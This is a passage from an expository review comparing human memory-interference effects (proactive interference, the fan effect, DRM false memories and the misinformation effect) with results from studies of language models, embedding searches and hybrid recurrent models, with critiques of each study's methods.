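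The effect also differs from the better-known "lost in the middle" problem, in which a model misses a fact because of its position in a long text. *Compress and Forget* (2026) notes that tests of that problem have one clear target among irrelevant material, whereas here the competing entries are earlier answers to the same question. It also finds that quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, worsens proactive interference.

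The order of the updates affects how accuracy falls. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some number of updates and then dropped abruptly to near zero. The straight-line decline is therefore partly due to the shuffling.

### Telling a model to forget

People can deliberately set aside material when told it no longer matters. Wang and Sun tested whether models can do the same by inserting sentences such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" shortly before the final updates. At 100 updates per category, the instruction changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Errors also clustered around the instruction, with models often giving a value from just before it.

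Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake conversation partway through the updates. It consisted of a question about the current values, an invented reply, and a new request. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45 without this interruption. The interruption may work like a change of context, which also reduces interference in people, for example when they learn two lists in different rooms.

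Asking models to reason first did not help in these tests. Among four pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they wrote out their reasoning, the reasoning version did better in only one pair. But the experiments ended in May 2025, and some reasoning models reached their output limit before answering.

### First values survive better than latest ones

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) measured interference in both directions with the same prompts. They used 46 categories, each with 3 to 300 values, and asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each category.

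With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both first and latest values. Accuracy for first values was still 96% with 50 values per category, then fell to 73% with 100, 46% with 200 and 25% with 300. For latest values, accuracy was about 3% with 300.

Chattaraj and Raj gave each model two scores across all the loads, one for accuracy on first values and one for accuracy on latest values. All 39 models scored higher on first values. The average difference was 1.73 times the standard deviation of the differences. Proactive interference was therefore stronger than retroactive interference in every model. People usually show the reverse when tested immediately after learning two lists equally well.

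One proposed reason is that every later token can attend to the start of a prompt, and models tend to give early tokens extra weight. But the design may also favour first values. The prompt lists all 46 of them in one block before any updates begin, while the latest values are scattered among outdated ones. With randomly ordered updates, finding all 46 latest values typically means going back about 200 pairs from the end. A fairer comparison would place the latest values in a block too.

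Chattaraj and Raj also suggest that new entries partly overwrite the first ones, and that larger models resist this because they have more room to keep entries apart. Overwriting is hard to reconcile with how attention works, since later text can't change the keys or contents of earlier tokens. Later entries could still compete with the first value when the model answers. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanations inside a model and that a single mechanism could produce both kinds of interference.

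### Does a larger model resist interference better?

The two papers differ on whether larger models resist proactive interference better. Wang and Sun found that they did, while the length of text a model could accept made no difference. Together, size and maximum length explained 26% of the variation among 30 models. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in resistance to retroactive interference but only 6% for proactive interference, and the 6% could easily be due to chance.

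Chattaraj and Raj attribute the disagreement to the larger share of mixture-of-experts models in their sample. These models use only some of their weights for each token, so their total size overstates the capacity they can use. Wang and Sun had also found that they performed no better than ordinary models of the same total size, and often worse.

Wang and Sun's evidence is better on this question. They analyzed only open models, whose sizes are public, and left out reasoning models. Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of proprietary models, and they list both GPT-5 and its "nano" version at 2.5 trillion weights. Some of their results for individual models are also odd. One small Llama model recalled none of the first values when each category had three values, but 76% when each had 300. Their averages across models are more trustworthy than the result for any single model, but a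 comparison of sizes depends on those individual results.

### Which wrong answers do models give?

Chattaraj and Raj classified about 15,000 errors. The table gives each error type as a percentage of the errors on that question, and includes 15 more models that completed only some of the tests.

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8 | 42.5 |
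| Another value from the same category | 46.0 | 56.1 |
| A value from a different category | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A value that was not in the prompt | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A nearly correct value | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Models almost never invented a value. Guo and colleagues found the same in their simple test with Qwen, where 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable and the other two came from elsewhere in the prompt.

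Wang and Sun did report more invented values at heavy loads, but they counted any value that had never been given for the category, which could include words from other categories. Chattaraj and Raj discarded any run in which they could extract answers for fewer than half the categories, which may have removed some of the worst breakdowns. Even so, interference within a prompt mostly produces real entries from the wrong place, so it explains why a chatbot might give someone's old address much better than it explains why one might make up an address.

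These errors are still hard for a user to spot. Chattaraj and Raj report that more than 97% of the wrong answers came with no sign of uncertainty.

Results differ on which old values intrude. Chattaraj and Raj found a bias towards early values when there were few updates, while Guo and colleagues found a bias towards recent ones. Repetition may also matter. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues about changing preferences, repeating an old preference near the question made the 7-billion-weight Qwen much more likely to give it. Moving a mention of the old preference closer to the question raised Qwen's share of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, even when the mention explicitly described the preference as no longer current. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position.

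### The fan effect in a prompt

In those experiments, several values competed to answer one question. The fan effect concerns facts that share a person or a place but can all be true together.

The first tests on language models gave weak results. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, showed six models lists of birds, vehicles and other things, and asked whether particular items were present. They treated a typical item, such as a robin among birds, as having a high fan from training. When an item was not on the list, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less confident that it was absent if it was more typical. None of the six models showed the effect for items on the list.

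Roberts and colleagues then gave those two models a version of Anderson's 26 sentences about people in places. Both models were less confident in rejecting an unstudied person-place pair when the person appeared in more sentences. When the place appeared in more sentences, the effect was weaker in Mistral and reversed in SOLAR. Neither change reliably affected confidence about studied pairs. Roberts and colleagues were unsure whether the small differences in probability would cause errors.

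Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer effect in GPT-4.1. With 32 sentences about people and places, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% at a fan of 1 to 91.5% at a fan of 2. They then tested fans of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20, using invented names for objects and locations so the model could not rely on associations from training.

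Each prompt contained 980 studied pairs, with all fan levels mixed together. The model then judged those pairs and 980 new ones, which recombined objects and locations from the studied pairs. Cao and colleagues did this five times with new names, for 9,800 judgments in total.

The hit rate barely changed, from 97.0% at a fan of 1 to 98.8% at a fan of 20, so the model still recognised the pairs it had studied. But its false-alarm rate on recombined pairs, which it had not studied, rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

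The result at a fan of 20 needs some caution because twenty objects and twenty locations can form only 400 different pairs, and the model studied 400 pairs. Some of those must have been repeats, or there would have been no unstudied pairs left to test. But false alarms had begun to rise by a fan of 3, so the trend doesn't depend on the result at 20.

Cao and colleagues also measured how strongly the model favoured each answer, using the log-odds

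a = ln(P(old) / P(new))

where "old" means that the model judges the pair to be a studied one. A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. The average for recombined pairs rose from about −4.7, equivalent to a 1% chance of answering "old", to about 0. The average for studied pairs rose too, from 6.6 to 8.3.

### Does the model divide its activation or add up familiarity?

The rise for studied pairs complicates a direct comparison with ACT-R, in which a larger fan should weaken the evidence for every studied pair.

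Cao and colleagues think the results fit a global-matching model better. In such a model, a test pair seems familiar to the extent that it resembles everything studied, added together. Suppose an exact match contributes 1, and a studied pair that shares only the object or only the location contributes 0.125. At a fan of f, a recombined pair shares its object with f studied pairs and its location with another f, so its familiarity is

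2f × 0.125 = 0.25f

A studied pair has one exact match and 2(f − 1) partial ones, which gives

1 + 0.25(f − 1) = 0.75 + 0.25f

If the model accepts any pair with a familiarity of at least 1, it accepts every studied pair at any fan and begins to accept recombined pairs at a fan of 4. As fan increases, hits stay high and false alarms rise, as in GPT-4.1.

In this example, the gap between the two kinds of pair stays the same. In GPT-4.1, recombined pairs gained more than studied ones, so the gap shrank. A standard measure of how well someone can tell the two apart is d′, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. The rates above give a d′ of about 2.8 at a fan of 1 and 2.2 at a fan of 20. However, d′ did not fall at every step in between, and Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted either theory to the individual judgments.

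The model answered all the test questions in one growing conversation, so each question and answer became part of the text it had to search. False alarms rose from 12.7% among the first questions to 64.9% among the last, while hits stayed near their maximum. This procedure probably raised the overall number of false alarms, but it should not have created the fan effect, because the fan levels were mixed at random.

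### How this compares with human speed and accuracy

In people, the main sign of the fan effect is a delay. These model experiments have no equivalent, because a model computes each token with the same sequence of layers however many rivals there are. A fan effect in its answers can appear only as a change in accuracy or probability. (A model that writes out its reasoning could take longer on harder questions, but that would measure the length of its text, not the time for one retrieval.)

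Human accuracy gives a closer comparison, although the results vary. When Schneider and Anderson controlled how long people had to respond, a larger fan made accuracy rise more slowly but did not lower its final level. In an earlier experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett (1977), where people had studied the pairs only briefly, a larger fan also lowered the final level. Schneider and Anderson estimated the final d′ in that experiment at 3.92 for a fan of 1 and 2.45 for a fan of 2. GPT-4.1's d′ fell from about 4.1 to 3.1 in the experiment with people and places.

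The model's pattern of rising false alarms and steady hits also partly matches human results. In an experiment by Reder and Ross (1983), which Cao and colleagues cite, false alarms to related sentences rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, with no consistent fall in hits. In Wickelgren and Corbett's data, false alarms rose from 3% to 7%, but hits also fell, from 98% to 90%.

### Is the right value still represented when the answer is wrong?

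When a model gives an old value, it might have lost track of the current one, or it might still represent the current value but select the old one. Guo and colleagues used a probe to test which was happening. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular piece of information from a model's internal vectors. They trained theirs on some dialogues about changing preferences and tested it on others.

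When the models answered with an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, out of 21 possibilities. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the labels, leaving the probe nothing real to learn, the average was between 3% and 6%. The current preference was only slightly harder to decode after a wrong answer than after a right one.

The models therefore usually still represented the right value. But a probe can find information that a model does not use, so Guo and colleagues also examined how the models selected their answers.

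In Qwen, old values received 19.4 percentage points more of the attention when the answer was wrong, after allowing for prompt length. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers matched each prompt that Qwen had got wrong with one in which the earlier values belonged to other variables. They then copied parts of the network's activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the attention keys of the old values closed 49% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value over the old one. Copying the key of the current value made the error worse.

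In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, later text could undo a repair. Replacing the current value's key corrected 92.8% of errors when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% of the same errors when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came between them.

Guo and colleagues then added an amount β directly to the current value's attention score and subtracted it from the old values' scores. This multiplies the ratio of the current value's weight to each old value's weight by e^(2β). In the earlier example with 80 old entries, a β of 1 would raise the latest entry's share from 20% to 65%.

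In five models with 3 to 9 billion weights, an adjustment tailored to each prompt raised accuracy by 45 to 79 percentage points and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. The same changes helped less when made at random positions or in random parts of the attention layers. This is strong evidence that those models had the information they needed but selected badly from it. A fixed adjustment worked less well, correcting only 13 of 491 errors in which a 14-billion-weight Qwen gave an old value.

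Directing attention to the current value isn't yet a practical remedy, because the software has to identify that value first. Adding the value to the end of the prompt worked even better in the Qwen models and Mistral, but not in Llama or Gemma.

Another approach is to keep outdated entries out of the prompt. Some AI agents store notes in an external memory and use a language model to decide which ones to replace. In one *StaleBench* (2026) comparison, a larger model left contradictory notes in the retrieved text 2.7% of the time, and a smaller one 65.3%. Even so, the current value ranked first for only 79% of queries with the larger model and 59% with the smaller one.

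### Newer models

The newest models handle simple versions of these tasks much better. Guo and colleagues gave models 36 prompts in which one variable had 256 old values. GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of them even when it reasoned first, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. The *pi-llm* page reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still become less accurate on Wang and Sun's task. That task asks for up to 46 values at once, which may explain the difference.

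Results on a related test, MRCR, have also improved. *TrajLong* (2026) describes the task as reproducing one particular response from a long conversation that contains several similar requests, eight in the hardest version. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Eight similar requests are far fewer than the hundreds of old values in the other experiments, so MRCR tests how well a model handles long conversations more than how well it handles many competing entries.

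Models from earlier in 2026 still had difficulty with more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software logs in which 2,048 operations moved items among 16 slots, then asked what a particular slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other responses hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they saw only the final contents of the slots.

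These failures may have little to do with interference. The answer does not appear anywhere in the log, so the model has to work it out by following a long chain of moves, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. A smaller comparison kept the operations and line numbers the same but changed when the moves took effect. Opus 4.8 answered 16 of 17 questions correctly when each effect was recorded where it happened, and 12 of 17 when a move took effect only after a later line confirmed it.

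## Do models fail the false-memory tests that people fail?

Language models mostly pass these tests while the exact words are still available to them. People who have studied a DRM list accept its critical lure almost as often as the words they heard, but they are answering from memory, while a model usually still has access to the list. When researchers remove the exact words and leave only an averaged or compressed version, models start to accept lures, sometimes more often than people do.

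### When the list is still in the prompt

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a version of Roediger and McDermott's recognition test. The model read eight lists of 15 words, then labelled 48 words as old or new. Of these, 24 came from the lists, eight were the critical lures, and 16 were associated with four lists that the model had not read.

GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, immediately and after a set of arithmetic problems. The delay could hardly have mattered, because the list stayed in the prompt. The model accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words, or roughly one of each per test. Two smaller open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, accepted no lures.

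Cao and colleagues count GPT-4.1's result as a human-like false memory, which seems generous. GPT-4.1 accepted all the list words but only about a ninth of the lures, and it accepted lures just six percentage points more often than other unstudied words.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, included a DRM test among five classic experiments on memory and executive functions, the mental skills that control attention and switching between tasks. They put 12 lists in the first message and then asked about 168 words, one message at a time. They repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt, so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording.

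| Model | Lures accepted (%) | Other unstudied words accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 20.2 | 0 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1.1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2, 7B | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 2, 72B | 0 | 0 |

All six models recognised at least 98% of the studied words. The smaller Gemma showed a lure effect, since it accepted a fifth of the lures but no unrelated unstudied words. The smaller Qwen accepted about a third of all unstudied words, related or not, so its errors don't show a lure effect. The larger model in each family accepted almost no lures, whereas people in the study that de Langis and colleagues use for comparison accepted 70%. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first, so the larger ones did not need to go through the list step by step to reject a lure.

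Newer models would probably do at least as well. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) found that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored near-perfectly on ten memory tasks. In one task, the models saw a sequence of words and judged whether each had appeared before. The task didn't use DRM lists, so it is only indirect evidence about lures. Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory generally made little difference.

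### Searching by similarity

Many AI systems keep long-term memories outside the language model, in a store that they search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The search scores each stored text by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's, which is their inner product when both vectors have length 1.

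Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, ran the DRM test on such vectors. They used 24 published lists and the embedding model BGE-large, and accepted a word if its similarity reached 0.82. No unrelated word reached that threshold, but the lures for 14 of the 24 lists (58%) did.

They compare this with a human "false alarm rate" of about 55% and stress that they tuned nothing to get the match. But 55% is Roediger and McDermott's figure for recall. Accepting or rejecting a given word is recognition, and the same students made more errors on that. A fairer comparison is the 60% that Chang and colleagues found with recognition tests alone, which is also close to 58%.

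Even that match would mean little, because the percentage depends on the threshold. Any threshold above the highest score for an unrelated word excludes all the unrelated words, but a higher threshold excludes more lures. The percentage also depends on the embedding model. *The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, again reports 58% for BGE-large, this time at a threshold of 0.864, but only 21%, or 5 lists, for MiniLM, a smaller model.

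The researchers work at Sentra, a San Francisco company, and declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs. These ties are a reason to look closely at their broad conclusions about AI memory products, though they don't make the results wrong.

The basic finding is that lures score higher than unrelated words. *The Price of Meaning* describes the test as comparing each word with the average of the list's vectors, which favors lures because they are similar to the words on the list. Suppose a list has 15 words, each pair of which has a similarity of 0.7, and the lure has a similarity of 0.75 with every one. A list word's inner product with the average is (1 + 14 × 0.7)/15 = 0.72, while the lure's is 0.75. Dividing both by the length of the average, 0.85, gives cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.88. The lure scores higher than any word on the list, as it did in the associative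 memory that summed its stored pairs.

This failure depends on the averaging. If the search compared the test word with each stored word separately, a list word would match its own vector with a similarity of 1, and the lure's best match would be 0.75, so a threshold of 0.9 would separate them perfectly. In real memories, the same thing rarely produces exactly the same vector twice, so the threshold has to be lower. Even so, similar vectors for related words are not enough to cause false recognition.

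### The lure theorem

*The Price of Meaning* also proves a theorem about when a lure must get through. It applies to any memory that gives each candidate x the score

f(x) = w·φ(x)

and accepts the candidate if the score reaches a threshold τ. Here φ(x) is the candidate's vector, and w is a vector of length 1 that represents the question, such as "Which words were on the list?"

Suppose the memory accepts every studied item with room to spare, so that each one scores at least τ + m, where m is the margin. Suppose also that the lure c lies close to a weighted average of the studied items:

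φ(c) = a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₖφ(xₖ) + ε

The weights a₁ to aₖ are zero or positive and add up to 1. The vector ε is the difference between the lure and the weighted average, and its length is at most δ. By the theorem, if δ is smaller than m, the memory also accepts the lure.

To prove it, take the score of both sides:

f(c) = a₁f(x₁) + … + aₖf(xₖ) + w·ε

The right-hand side, apart from w·ε, is a weighted average of scores that are all at least τ + m, so that average is at least τ + m too. Because w has length 1 and ε has length at most δ, w·ε is at least −δ. The lure therefore scores at least τ + m − δ, which is above τ whenever δ is smaller than m.

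With a threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.2 and a δ of 0.1, for example, the lure must score at least 0.6. If the lure is exactly a weighted average, δ is zero and no margin is needed, because the lure scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring studied item. Any threshold that accepts all the studied items therefore accepts the lure too.

### Do its assumptions hold?

The proof is correct, but its conditions are harder to meet than they look. In cosine similarity every vector has length 1, while the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, so a lure that isn't a studied item can't equal such an average. In the example with 15 words, the lure is at least 0.47 away from every weighted average of the list. The theorem would apply only if the list words exceeded the threshold by more than 0.47. They score 0.85, so the threshold would have to be below 0.38. With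 a threshold of 0.8 the search still accepts the lure, but only because the lure is more central than the list words, which the theorem does not require.

The published results have the same problem. Ray Barman and colleagues report that δ was smaller than the margin for all 24 lures, and that the test confirms the theorem "without exception". But the search accepted only 14 of the lures. It would have accepted all 24 if every list had met the theorem's conditions at the threshold used in the test, so at least ten lists did not meet them at that threshold.

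The theorem also requires the memory to accept every studied item, which human memory does not do. A memory that is allowed to miss some items can reject the lure by raising its threshold, although if the lure is very central, the memory may then reject most of the list too.

Finally, the memory must score every candidate with the same w. A search that compares each test word with its closest stored match doesn't do this, so it can reject the lure.

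### Is there no escape?

Ray Barman and colleagues combine this result with others about forgetting into what they call a no-escape theorem, which states that a memory of this kind can't eliminate both forgetting caused by interference and false recall of associated items. The theorem includes exceptions for memories that use a different kind of retrieval, add a separate check or an exact record of what happened, or let the number of useful dimensions grow without limit.

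Those exceptions cover many real systems. Ray Barman and colleagues tested five systems, and one that searched for keywords accepted no lures. They discount it because its results agreed with a similarity search on only 15.5% of queries. They conclude that it avoided interference by giving up usefulness, but agreement with another search method is a poor measure of usefulness.

A system could also search by similarity and then check the exact words of what it found. In a DRM test the check would reject every lure, and the system could still search by meaning when the user wanted that. Ray Barman and colleagues reply that the similarity part of such a system remains vulnerable, which is true but matters much less if the check catches the mistakes. Their earlier paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting*, more carefully described a trade-off, "not a strict impossibility".

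A language model with the list in its prompt is another exception. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 rejected all 24 lures. Ray Barman and colleagues attribute this to explicit reasoning that overrides the model's confusable internal vectors. But the larger models that de Langis and colleagues tested passed without writing out any reasoning, so direct access to the exact words may be enough to explain the result. *The Price of Meaning* also lists a rejection rate for knowledge stored in the model's weights, but the researchers put the list in the prompt for that test too.

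### What a compressed memory accepts

If having the exact words protects a model from lures, removing them should cause the model to make the same error people do. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found a way to test this in hybrid models, which have two kinds of memory for their prompt. Some layers use ordinary attention, while recurrent layers compress the whole prompt into a fixed-size state that they update as each token arrives.

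The researchers ran each model on a list of 8 to 10 words and saved both of its memories. They then asked, for example, whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list, either with both memories or with one deleted. With both, no model accepted any lure. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers when the model had only one memory.

| Model | State only: lures | State only: unrelated words | State only: listed words | Attention only: lures | Attention only: unrelated words | Attention only: listed words |
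|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 87 | 10 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 89 | 1 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 86 |
| Falcon-H1, 3B | 45 | 0 | 72 | 5 | 1 | 71 |
| Falcon-H1, 7B | 99 | 18 | 99 | 60 | 56 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 29 | 1 | 48 | 29 | 20 | 100 |
| Falcon-H1, 34B | 72 | 0 | 100 | 32 | 11 | 86 |

The first four models, which the researchers tested most thoroughly, falsely answered "yes" to between 45% and 99% of lures when using only their recurrent state. Three of the four could barely tell lures from listed words, and people have much the same difficulty.

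With only its recurrent state, the 7-billion-weight Falcon accepted 18% of the unrelated control words, while the other three models accepted 10% or fewer. With only attention, it accepted more than half of the words that weren't on the list, both related and unrelated. Part of its 99% acceptance rate for lures may therefore come from a general tendency to answer yes when half its memory is missing, though the 81-point gap between lures and unrelated words is still very large.

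Afendulev and colleagues ran the two largest models only once. Using the state alone, the larger Qwen recognized only 48% of listed words and accepted 29% of lures, a pattern like that of patients with amnesia. The two memories are less clearly separated in these models, because they also accepted about 30% of lures using attention alone.

### Why the two memories behave differently

The recurrent state resembles the gist trace of fuzzy-trace theory because it adds everything into one place. Its update rules are more elaborate than a plain sum, but it has the same problem as the associative memory. A lure's many partial matches can add up to as much as a list word's exact match plus its partial ones.

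Attention is more like the verbatim trace, because it keeps the matches separate and exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose a list has nine words that overlap with one another by 0.5, and a lure that overlaps with each by 0.55. If attention multiplies each overlap by 20 before taking exponentials, more than 99.9% of the attention from a list word goes to that word's own entry. The lure has no entry, so its attention is split evenly, with 11% going to each of the nine words. Attention then returns a mixture of the list words, which gives the model good evidence that the lure itself is missing.

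Other results from the same study support this division. When Afendulev and colleagues asked for a value from a short dictionary, the first four models never got it right from the recurrent state alone, but got 64% to 99% right from attention alone. The pattern reversed for instructions about which language to use. These models answered in the requested language 61% to 79% of the time with only the state, and 5% or less with only attention. The 9-billion-weight Qwen could usually name the requested language from attention alone, but still answered in English.

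The recurrent state also produced errors that combined parts of different words. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", a model might accept "sunlight". People make the same kind of mistake. The smallest Qwen accepted 32% of such combinations, but only 18% or 5% when the list contained just one of the two parts. The largest Qwen didn't show this effect and accepted about half of the words in every case.

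Deleting one memory is a drastic intervention because it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention record of one prompt with the recurrent state of another. In the first four models, the answer's fact came from the attention record and its language from the recurrent state at least 87% of the time. But they did not run this check with lures. A hybrid model may also have learned to rely on attention for exact words, and purely recurrent models do keep some exact recall.

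Wang and colleagues removed the text in another way, by letting a model write up to four short notes about what it had read and then answer from the notes alone. This brought its scores on several tasks, including word recognition, closer to human scores, though its pattern of forgetting was not always human-like. A note such as "words to do with sleeping" would be a gist trace, so DRM lists would be an obvious next test.

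A model's weights are also a fixed-size store and might produce the same errors. But none of these studies trained a model on the lists and then tested its recall without the lists in the prompt.

### Do false statements in a prompt cause a misinformation effect?

Models also repeat false statements from their prompts. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) compares models' handling of false information to the misinformation effect and argues that models neglect how reliable a source is. However, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) found that false statements lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca more when the prompt attributed the statements to a more credible source, which counts against the claim that models neglect reliability.

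Such statements can change a model's answers, but they do not change the knowledge in its weights, though the 2023 paper concludes that they can modify a model's knowledge of the world.

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly on its own, added a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. Five of the six models switched more often when the paragraph came from the user than when it appeared as an earlier reply by the model.

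Four of the models were also available without instruction-tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what users ask. The paragraph influenced those versions most when it appeared as an earlier reply by the model. After instruction-tuning, it influenced three of the four most when it came from the user. A warning about misinformation helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made no significant difference to the open models. These results look more like learned deference to the user than a failure of memory.

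Models also often fail to detect that a passage is false. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models whether invented passages contained misinformation. Among passages that contradicted a simple fact, GPT-4o flagged 91% when it had learned the fact and 88% when it hadn't. The corresponding rates for the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 were only 14% and 9%. These are hit rates, so a model that flagged every passage would score 100%.

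The studies differ from the experiment by Loftus and colleagues in what the model or person has learned and what they can still see during the test. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) comes closer to the human experiment by putting the false statements into the training data.

| | Loftus and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Tian and Rizoiu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original information | One set of slides | A fact learned in training | A fact learned in training |
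| False information | A detail in a later question | A paragraph in the prompt | 1,000 statements per fact in further training |
| Visible at the test | Neither | The false paragraph | Neither |
| Comparison | A neutral or accurate question | The same question without the paragraph | The same training with true statements |
| Question about the source | Yes, in a follow-up | No | No |

The prompt experiments lack an original episode like the accident in the slides. A model learns the capital of France from many texts rather than from a single event. There is also no source to confuse, because the false paragraph is still in the prompt, in a marked position. The objection that McCloskey and Zaragoza raised about people applies fully here, since the model may be answering from the false paragraph while the original fact remains intact.

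Tian and Rizoiu removed the false text before the test, so their models had to rely on their weights. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Afterwards the models favoured the false capital on 96% to 100% of direct questions. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick one of eight cities. The false training raised how often the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, and for six of the eight models it still picked the true capital at least 79% of the time.

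A different question could therefore still retrieve much of the original knowledge, as McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test did in people. But the false training lowered the share of correct choices in every model.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts that exaggerated how many people police had arrested for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Afterward, 15 of the model's 36 accounts of the fires included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The model sometimes produced this claim after it had lost the false number, which looks like gist outlasting verbatim detail in the weights.

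A closer test of the misinformation effect would give the model an event to remember, such as an accident at a stop sign. The model would read a description of the accident, then a second account that mentions a yield sign, and then say which sign the first description contained. With both texts in the prompt, a good model would probably just look up the answer. The test would be more informative if the texts were removed and the model had only a recurrent state or a few notes. The system built by Wang and colleagues lets a model overwrite its notes, so an experimenter could read them to see whether the stop sign had disappeared or was still there without a record of its source.

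## Does interference explain why models invent facts about little-known people and places?

When someone asks a chatbot about a minor footballer or a small town and supplies no documents, the answer has to come from the model's weights. Wrong answers usually contain plausible details. Some of these errors probably occur because facts about better-known footballers and towns interfere with facts about obscure ones in overlapping storage. But a model can also go wrong because it never learned the fact, can't retrieve a fact it stored, or has an internal signal that marks an unfamiliar name as familiar. Most tests on obscure subjects only count wrong answers, so they don't show which cause is responsible.

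### Why are famous subjects the easiest?

The fan effect seems to predict the opposite of what models do. Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested ten models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and found that the models struggled with the less popular facts (*When Not to Trust Language Models*). A model has stored far more facts about Paris than about a nearby village, so under the fan effect each fact about Paris should be harder to recall.

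Famous people and places have more facts attached to them (a larger fan), but those facts also tend to be repeated more often in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in the training data of OLMo, an open model, with how likely the model was to recall them. Recall rose steadily with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment that inserted invented facts into the training data of small models a set number of times. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

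In ACT-R's equations, practice could easily hide a fan effect. Suppose a model is trained on 5 facts about a village, 4 times each, and 500 facts about a capital city, 10,000 times each. If the subject supplies half the cue weight, the city's larger fan lowers the activation of each of its facts by ½ ln 100, or 2.3, compared with the village's. The extra practice raises it by ln 2,500, or 7.8, so the city's facts end up 5.5 higher despite the fan effect. Good recall of famous subjects is therefore not evidence for or against a fan effect in the weights.

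### What would a fair test hold constant?

How often a subject appears in the training data is a poor measure of how much practice a model has had with a particular fact about it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* notes that studies of natural text tend to count mentions of the subject, although many sentences that mention a person don't state the fact in question. A footballer's name might appear in thousands of match reports and his birthplace in two of them.

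A fair test would use invented people. An experimenter could train a model on one fact about some of them, five about others and 25 about others, then ask for each person's birthplace. Each fact would appear equally often and at similar points in training, the names would be equally similar, and the birthplaces would be equally common. Each fact would also need to be worded in the same number of ways. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. Even after further training on question-answering, the models could answer questions about a fact only if the original training had stated it in several ways. Famous facts are worded in more ways than obscure ones, which could help models recall them regardless of how many facts they have learned about the same person.

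People with more facts would also be named in more sentences, and the extra mentions might help the model represent their names distinctly. The experimenter would therefore need a control group of people who are named just as often, but in sentences that state no facts about them. Giving everyone the same total number of mentions would not solve the problem, because the model would then see each fact about a person with many facts less often.

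Nobody seems to have published such a test. Cao and colleagues varied fan only among facts in the prompt. Roberts and colleagues describe their test with robins and other typical items as measuring a fan effect from pretraining, but they too asked the model about a list in the prompt, not about anything it had learned about robins. Palit and colleagues stored invented biographies in the weights, but gave every person the same six attributes, so fan never varied.

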